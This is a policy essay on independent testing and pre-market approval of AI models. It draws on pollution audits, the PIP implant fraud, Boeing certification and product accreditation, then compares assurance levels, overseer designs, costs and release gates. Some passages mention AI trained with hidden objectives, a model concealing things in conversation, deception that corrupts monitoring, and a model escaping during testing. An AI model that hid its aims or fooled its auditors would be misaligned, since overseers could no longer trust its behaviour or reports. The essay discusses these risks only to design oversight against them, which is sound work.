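*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third-party assessors as those outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Another department of the same company could qualify under that definition, which product certification would not normally allow. Brundage and colleagues also consider internal auditors too close to their company to reassure outsiders.

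Four questions help to establish how independent a tester is:

- Does the developer own, govern or employ the tester?
- Who pays, and does the payment depend on the result?
- Who chooses the tester, and who can replace it?
- Who decides what the public may read?

Testing organisations have made their own proposals. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or give them other significant business, no payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. But the letter seems to let developers choose their evaluators.

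Drug research shows why control over publication matters. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%. According to Brundage and colleagues, some AI developers' reports on new models do not name the outside testers.

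The tester's staff may have personal conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses an invented example to criticise AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is testing the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would miss several of these conflicts because its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers.

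The example is exaggerated, and AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Stricter rules would be hard to apply now, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them and own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks.

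Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and no disclosure form prevents that. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same pressure.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the tester comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports.

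But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

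1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

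The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors. They found that the auditors had wrongly reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of the audits. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the pollution readings they reported were 50% to 70% higher. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

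The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeat measurements would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

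An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could keep the exact version of the model that an evaluator tested and ask a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating tests would work well for counting how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but less well for judging whether users are becoming too attached to it, because two honest teams might disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, while far fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models.

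### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark after certification by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

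TÜV Rheinland's main task was to audit PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. During that time the auditors never had an implant tested, and they never inspected the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

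PIP did not own TÜV Rheinland, and no court has found that the notified body knew about the fraud. It was a separate company with certified expertise and would have passed most tests of independence, but it saw only what PIP chose to show it. European law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

### Boeing's examiners

Many of the people who check a new Boeing aircraft for the American government work for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises them to approve parts of the design on its behalf. It relied heavily on this arrangement when it certified the 737 MAX, whose new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. An international review later found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

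Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did this work for the FAA perceived possible undue pressure. Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A serious argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA's acting head also told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who does the work, and added penalties for managers who interfere.

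*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Like Boeing's examiners, these evaluators would work alongside engineers facing deadlines, but the developer would not employ them. That difference would matter a lot, provided that the developer could not remove them for finding problems.

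### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit every year but has achieved very little. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84. In discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

*Null Compliance* (2024) searched 391 employers' websites and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance".

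Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may have decided they did not have to publish them. A separate study by the Ada Lovelace Institute found only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless there are also standards for measurement, a way to tell the people affected when a system fails a check, a requirement that companies correct the faults, and clearly assigned responsibilities for everyone involved. New York had a standard calculation and a duty to publish, but did not require anyone to correct faults.

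### How product laboratories stay competent

A government that relies on private laboratories needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. For product testing, this is usually accreditation against international standards.

ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. A laboratory that measures lead in paint, for example, must show that its method works, calibrate its instruments, estimate the uncertainty in its results and keep records that would let someone repeat the test. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation, and the body may not advise a client on designing a product it will certify.

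An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to watch a laboratory's staff at work and repeats the visits at regular intervals. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, each measures them without knowing the right answer, and the organiser compares the results. Accreditation bodies assess one another, so that an authority in one country has grounds to trust a laboratory in another.

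Even in product safety law, independence is sometimes a matter of degree. The CPSC can accept a toy company's own laboratory if the laboratory is accredited and has safeguards against pressure from the rest of the company.

A testing body that performs badly can lose its status and most of its business. The CPSC can withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory, and EU countries can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. Injured people may also sue. In a 2017 case over PIP breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, while a French appeal court held the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, negligent in 2021. EU product law normally requires notified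 bodies to carry liability insurance, so their insurers have a financial interest in how well they work.

AI testing has little of this yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the work fragmented and largely ad hoc. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. A laboratory can buy a paint sample with a known lead content, but AI testers have no equivalent reference model with a known tendency to deceive.

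An accreditation body could assess candidates by asking them to find a fault deliberately trained into a model, with a different hidden fault each time. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar exercise. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded.

*Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government agency NTIA, also warns that credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators if they are too stringent or if too few bodies control them. This young field needs the academics and small non-profit groups that do much of its work, and strict requirements could exclude them.

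### Who tests AI models now

Brundage and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profit organisations and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The total number of evaluators has probably grown since.

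Developers do not always use outside assessors as a check on themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some outside assessments serve less to verify safety claims than to add specialist knowledge or extra staff during busy periods. That work is useful, but someone hired to help finish the testing is poorly placed to question the release.

The internal controls that developers commit to in writing are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company may do more than its policy promises, but outsiders cannot easily check.

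What evaluators can discover depends heavily on their access:

- With black-box access, they send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would.
- With grey-box access, they see some of the inside as well, such as the model's written reasoning, its internal probabilities for each word or parts of the training records.
- With white-box access, they can examine the model's weights and internal activity, and can retrain it to find out what it does without its safeguards.

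According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only the same black-box access as the public, and even those with early access often have just a few weeks. In the hidden-objective experiment, the three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if a model can conceal things in conversation.

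More access does not guarantee a better report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. PIP's auditors, for example, went inside the factory eight times, but that access did not ensure a good report.

### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), differ in time, access and cost.

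| Level | Time | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, samples of training records, interviews with staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
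| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, any record or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections, several separate teams | Methods of cheating that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

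An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that customers are using the model they examined, which guards against a "golden sample". At AAL-3, they could say that no large training run had taken place without their knowledge.

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the companies closest to the frontier should reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if enough investment began soon.

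Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could easily have missed PIP's fraud. Short-notice inspections of buildings appear only at AAL-4, although European medical device makers already have to accept surprise visits. An AI regulator could reasonably ask for such inspections at a much lower level.

### Protecting weights and test questions

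Developers have good reasons to limit access. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be very valuable to a competitor and could let criminals run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions.

Older industries manage similar risks with fairly simple methods. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study the confidential records in a closed room and report only its conclusions. AI evaluators can work in the developer's offices, on monitored computers, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. The developer can split the work so that no outsider sees everything. An auditor can give the full report to the company's board and the regulator, and publish a version without the sensitive details.

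A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even during use, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

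MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a newer pilot between Google and AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage founded. Google's researchers write that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This arrangement solves a problem for tests of hacking skill, where the questions may be secret, but it does not help an auditor who needs to interview staff or read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release.

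### Five designs for AI

People who want outside testing have proposed quite different bodies to do or supervise it. Where a proposal leaves details open, the table uses those of the institution the proposal is modelled on.

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints the tester | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Ministers | Ministers |
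| Competing accredited laboratories | The developer | The developer | The accreditation body; the developer can also go elsewhere |
| Licensed independent verification organisations | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The licensing authority |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | Member companies, through fees | The body itself, which uses its own examiners | A government regulator |
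| Overseer of auditors | A levy on companies | A regulator appoints the overseer; companies choose their auditors | The overseer can bar an auditor; the regulator can remove the overseer's board members |

A government institute does not need developers' money, and it can see classified information about weapons. But ministers who want to attract AI investment may not welcome a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology, and would rather not give any one institution so much power over AI.

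Competing laboratories could grow faster and specialise, as they have for toys and electrical goods. But this arrangement also most resembles Gujarat's failed system, because the company being tested is the laboratory's customer. The audits that six companies promised under the White House Accord have the same weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the rules favoured accredited firms.

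The Center for Democracy and Technology explains that independent verification organisations would certify models against particular claims or requirements. California's unsuccessful SB 813 would have used such organisations. Licensing lets the state shut down a careless certifier, but it would not stop developers from preferring the most lenient of those licensed.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that most American securities brokers must join. It writes rules, examines its members and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht.

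A testing body modelled on FINRA could pay well enough to hire experts, and developers could not choose a more lenient examiner. But three or four AI companies might provide most of its income, whereas FINRA has thousands of members, so no single broker dominates it. Those AI companies could also write rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. Without a government regulator above it, the body would be little more than an industry association.

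Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models, including those of leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. But a rival would have a reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults, or to overlook them in the hope of the same treatment.

An overseer of auditors would check the organizations that test AI models rather than test the models itself. Brundage and colleagues cite the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. The board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules. In Europe, a think tank called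 interface wants the AI Office to accredit and supervise a network of evaluators.

Oversight of this kind includes the repeat measurements used in Gujarat, but not the random assignment or central fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of money, such as insurers or an industry levy, but do not choose between them because there is little evidence on how well each works. At AAL-3, they would not let the audited company pay.

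The evidence favours a system in which an overseer accredits several private evaluators, assigns them to developers, pays them from a levy and has another team repeat some of their tests. The largest companies should be able to afford this. Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028, and even a $600,000 audit would cost a company of that size only about 0.12% of its revenue. Finding enough evaluators would be harder. If only three organisations can test models for biological weapons risks and two have recently worked for the developer, the overseer has only one independent organisation to assign.

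## What an equivalent obligation would require

Suppose a developer has trained a new general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants to offer the model in Britain as a consumer chatbot and sell access to businesses that will build their own products on it. It expects the chatbot to have three million monthly users. No British law requires the developer to test the model before release. Parliament could impose that duty through self-declaration, third-party certification or pre-market approval. The thresholds and deadlines here are illustrative, but a real act would need figures of the same kind.

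### Three ways to write the duty

Under self-declaration, the law would treat a model much like an air fryer. Because complying would cost developers fairly little, the duty could cover every general-purpose model sold to businesses and every chatbot with more than 100,000 monthly users in Britain. The act would set essential requirements, for instance that a chatbot must not encourage users to harm themselves and that a model must not give substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon. The developer would test the model against a recognised standard or justify its own method, an executive would sign the declaration, and the chatbot could launch the same day. A regulator could later demand the file and order the developer to fix or withdraw the model, and the developer could appeal the order.

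The core of the evidence file would be the same under all three versions. It would identify the exact model, instructions and filters, analyse the risks, report every relevant test (including failures), and explain how the developer will monitor the model and, if necessary, switch it off. It should also name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At this developer, a board committee might oversee the risks while the head of the chatbot team owns them. Business customers would get a summary of the file, so a firm building a homework helper could see whether anyone had tested the model on children's questions.

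Certification costs more, so it would cover fewer products: chatbots with more than a million monthly users, chatbots designed for children or companionship, and the models behind them. The act would need to set pass marks. For example, a product might have to give no harmful replies in 3,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis, and refuse no more than 5% of ordinary questions, which is China's limit. An overseer would assign the evaluator and pay it from a levy. The evaluator would have 30 working days, made up of the 20 that Samwald and colleagues suggest for most tests and ten to write up the results.

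A certification law also needs a way to settle disputes. According to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), EU medical device law has no structured procedure for a manufacturer that disagrees with its notified body, so the two sides negotiate privately or go to court. The Commission proposed letting either side take the dispute to the authority responsible for the notified body. In the British example, the overseer could order a second evaluator to repeat a disputed test.

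Approval would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to smaller ones that the regulator designates for dangerous abilities. The developer would submit a safety case, and the regulator would have 60 working days to approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on publishing the weights. The act must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Approving late applications automatically could release a dangerous model, and refusing them automatically would let officials block a model by doing nothing. A better rule would let the developer ask a tribunal to order a decision within ten working days.

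Consumer groups should also be able to challenge an approval. If only developers can appeal, the regulator will face legal challenges for being too strict but never for being too lenient.

| | Self-declaration | Third-party certification | Pre-market approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threshold | All general-purpose models sold to businesses; chatbots with over 100,000 monthly users | Chatbots with over 1 million monthly users, or for children or companionship; the models behind them | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or designated as dangerous |
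| Requirements | Essential requirements; standards optional | Fixed tests and pass marks | A convincing case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Evidence file | Core file, kept for inspection | Core file, plus access for the evaluator | Core file, safety case, and access to the model without its safeguards |
| Tester | The developer | An evaluator assigned by the overseer | The developer, then the regulator and an assigned evaluator |
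| Decision-maker | A named executive | The certification body | The regulator |
| Deadline | File complete by release | 30 working days | 60 working days, with one pause for more evidence |
| Right of appeal | To a tribunal, against a withdrawal order | To the overseer, then a tribunal | To a tribunal, for the developer or a consumer group |

### What each version still lacks

Self-declaration could start soonest. It needs a regulator with power over online services, because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 covers only tangible items. It also needs standards, or each developer will set itself an easy test. Standards bodies could begin with narrow hazards, such as harmful chatbot replies to users who mention suicide.

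Certification needs an overseer, a levy, accredited evaluators and pass marks in those standards. Some firms will prepare for the work before they have the legal status to do it. BSI, a British standards and certification company, published its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) for the AI Act while it was still working towards designation as a notified body for AI.

The threshold largely determines how many evaluators a country needs. Suppose each assessment takes five people six weeks. Forty frontier releases a year would then require 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 people working full-time. Three hundred chatbots would require 9,000 person-weeks, or about 200 people. That is a large share of the few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues counted worldwide.

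Approval needs a new statutory power and a regulator large enough to use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends funding at least comparable to that of other safety regulators, with some of the money coming from large developers. Its examples are Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with about £90 million and 700 staff. The AI Security Institute's £66 million is not far below the nuclear regulator's revenue, but the institute has far fewer technical staff and no power to refuse approval.

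In the United States, Congress would also have to draft such a power with unusual care. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An AI regulator that relied on a vague definition of "dangerous model" could easily lose in court.

### Three published designs

Researchers disagree about the stage at which approval should be required. For *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends requiring regulators' approval before a model reaches the market, with third-party audits as part of the process, and a second approval for high-risk applications. In the British example, the developer would need approval for the model, and a business using it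 to recommend medical treatment might need separate approval from the medicines regulator.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's methods suit finished applications best. Identifying every possible harm of a base model in advance may be impossible, so the institute would start with compulsory documentation. It also suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide to systemic risk. The comparison with finance fits the developer's business customers well, because if a thousand firms build on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day, much as one bank's failure can spread to others.

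The AI Now Institute also wants companies to prove that their products work. The maker of a homework helper would have to show that pupils learn more with it, which can be measured. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate regulation" as the last of four stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then protect the model against theft, and report how they use their data centres. At the release gate, a regulator could authorise the model or require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The government could enforce the scheme by allowing only developers who take part to access advanced chips. Belfield favours a computing threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, partly because only a few companies train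 such models, and each does so only once or twice a year.

The disagreement is largely about which harms matter most. A tester can check whether a model helps with a chemical weapon before knowing what anyone will build on it, which supports a gate for the model itself. Whether a companion app isolates teenagers depends on the app's design, which supports the AI Now Institute's focus on applications. Belfield's threshold would not cover such an app if it ran on a small model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two gates would cover both harms but would be affordable only if few applications had to pass the second.

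### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for the AI Act differ widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for a high-risk system already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules. The origin of that range is unclear, and it is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which gives a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The highest total, about €17,500, is well below the range in Mills.

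The Commission took these figures from its 2021 impact assessment and admits that reliable calculations do not yet exist, because most of the Act did not apply when it wrote the document. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises a 2021 supporting study that estimated roughly €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it. That implies a product costing about €176,000, far less than a frontier model costs.

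Much of the disagreement concerns quality management systems, a company's written procedures for controlling its own work. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's study, estimates that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. DigitalEurope (2026), an industry association, puts the cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €319,000 to set up and €150,000 a year to maintain. Costs for a medical device company adding AI to an existing product will probably be closer to the low estimates, while a start-up's may be closer to DigitalEurope's.

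Outside assessment may also cost more than the Commission expected. At BSI's standard rates, a company with one site would pay €6,535 to apply and at least €13,068 for the minimum three-day review of its documents and models. If the review of its quality system also took three days, that would add €7,170, and the cheapest annual management fee is €2,720. The total is about €29,500. BSI's discount for small companies would reduce it to about €25,100, which is still more than three times the top of the Commission's range for verification.

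Standards would reduce the cost of compliance. In a Commission survey of companies preparing early for the Act, a fifth of respondents expected compliance to cost at least 80% more without harmonised standards or similar tools. The survey had only 44 responses, so the figure is a rough guide.

None of these estimates covers the developer in the British example. The $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of audit is a better guide. If the developer spent $200 million on its model, even the higher figure would add only 0.3% to that cost, compared with 20% for a start-up that spent $3 million.

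### Delay and the advantage to large firms

A 60-day review would delay each model's release, but the delays would not add up, because the developer could train its next model while the regulator examined the current one. British users would always be about 12 weeks behind, but new models would still arrive just as often. Developers will object that the review is far too long when their rivals release new models every few months, but if every competitor faced the same wait, the developer that finished first would usually still release first.

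Delays would do more damage if they were unequal. A regulator that took four weeks over one company's model and 16 over another's would be deciding which company led the market. Fixed deadlines help. Starting early does too, since evaluators can test a model during training as well as afterwards, as Belfield suggests. Developers should also be able to fix a security flaw at once and file the paperwork later.

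Delaying a release can also harm people. If a new model responds better to suicidal users than the old one does, a 12-week delay will hurt some of them. As with delays in drug approval, nobody will be able to identify the people an earlier release would have helped. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every chatbot, but it is weaker for models that could help someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands.

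The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies. The AI Now Institute criticises the FDA's system on similar grounds. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. Two critics of licensing it quotes, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, called the idea "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Suspicion is reasonable when a market leader asks for a licence that its smaller rivals would struggle to get.

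Lower fees would help a little. BSI takes 20% off for the smallest companies, and the Commission has proposed compulsory reductions of 50% for micro and 25% for small medical device firms. But a discount doesn't reduce the hours a small company's engineers spend preparing the file. A threshold based on computing power or number of users helps more, because most start-ups never reach it. For companies that do, a levy proportional to revenue would be fairer than a fixed fee. As with toys, even a small firm should have to test for the worst hazards.

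### False reassurance

A certificate can make people less careful. Parents may assume that a certified chatbot is safe for a child, and a business may skip its own tests because the model has already passed. Even after a medicine is approved, as the AI Now Institute points out, doctors can decline to recommend it and insurers can refuse to pay for it. A teenager who downloads a chatbot normally has no such adviser.

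The act could limit the problem by controlling what companies may claim. The developer could publish a certificate that named the version, the hazards tested and the expiry date, but it could not advertise its chatbot as "government approved" or "safe". A business customer that built a homework helper on the model could not use the model's certificate to promote it. The certificate should not shield the developer from lawsuits.

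These rules would not stop a busy parent from trusting an official-looking mark. For chatbots, it may be better to publish test results in a register for businesses, journalists and researchers than to use a mark.

### Political misuse of a power to block

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to suppress political opinions, as China's does. An approval law could make this difficult by listing the hazards that justify a refusal and excluding lawful opinion as a ground. It could also require written reasons, give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and forbid ministers from deciding individual cases. A tribunal could review each refusal quickly. Some weapons-related tests would have to stay secret, so the tribunal would need judges and advisers who are allowed to see them.

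The danger remains without an approval law, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. A statute with clear limits might have restrained officials more, but it would also make blocking a model a routine power. A later government with a large majority could widen the list of hazards. Drafters should ask whether they would trust their political opponents with the law.

### Release from abroad and mutual recognition

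The developer might be based abroad, in California or Shanghai, so the usual solution is to regulate whoever supplies users in the country. The EU's AI Act does this. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that most of the burden falls on American companies, which are the leading suppliers to Europe, and could weaken them in competition with China. The rule also covers Chinese developers that serve European users, though it doesn't apply to what they sell at home.

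Enforcement is easiest against a company with staff, customers or revenue in the country. Britain could fine such a company, ask app stores to remove its chatbot and forbid British businesses from building on its model. It could do little about people who use a foreign website through a virtual private network or download open weights. A developer might also decide that the British market is too small to justify complying, and British users would then lose a product available elsewhere.

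Mutual recognition would reduce the burden on companies that sell in several countries. In the simplest version, a regulator accepts test results from another country but makes its own decision. The Medical Device Single Audit Program already lets medical device makers have one audit for several regulators. The European Commission estimates that letting the programme cover EU requirements would save about 5,800 manufacturers an average of €16,000 each, or €92.2 million a year in total.

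This should work well for some AI tests. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent when a London laboratory tests it, it will probably do so in Washington too, provided both laboratories test the same version. Belfield expects developers to support common procedures because they do not want to send slightly different information to a dozen regulators.

Test results are less useful in other countries when language or culture matters. A chatbot that responds sensibly to a suicidal teenager in English may fail in Polish, and a test of loyalty to "core socialist values" has no use in Britain. Countries can also accept the same result but disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. Recognising foreign certificates as well as foreign test results would be riskier, because developers could seek certification in the most lenient country. PIP needed certification from only one notified body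 to sell its implants throughout the EU.

Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to develop common safeguards and inspect compliance. Critics reply that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield answers that tests will supply evidence on the danger, that training a frontier model needs enormous, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The point about data centres is a good one for training, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

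### Consumer harms and catastrophic risks

Product-style rules suit harms that affect users one at a time and show up in complaints. If a chatbot flatters people or gives poor advice about rashes, the developer can measure the problem, correct it and compensate those it hurt. A few failures will get through, as they do with air fryers, and the standard can improve in response. For most of these harms, it is probably enough for developers to declare their own compliance, with certification for chatbots aimed at children or lonely people.

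Waiting for an attack to learn the right pass mark is unacceptable when the model could help someone build a biological weapon that kills thousands. Most of the victims would never have used the chatbot, and the developer could not compensate them all. The danger may also begin before release, if somebody steals the model or it escapes during a test.

Nuclear and aviation licensing are closer comparisons for such risks because they cover the organisation as well as the product. In Britain, a company needs a site licence before it can build or run a nuclear power station, and the regulator examines its staff, management and emergency plans. The regulator can also hold up work at important stages. In aviation, regulators approve an airliner's design, certify the airline separately, and can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash. Aviation licensing fits AI agents quite well because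 investigators can learn from many small incidents. Nuclear licensing fits biological weapons better because it has to prevent accidents too rare and too serious to learn from.

Nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor and can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but AI developers cannot calculate the chance that a model will behave dangerously. A licence for an AI model would therefore have to depend more on the safeguards around the model, the security of its weights and the developer's ability to shut it down.

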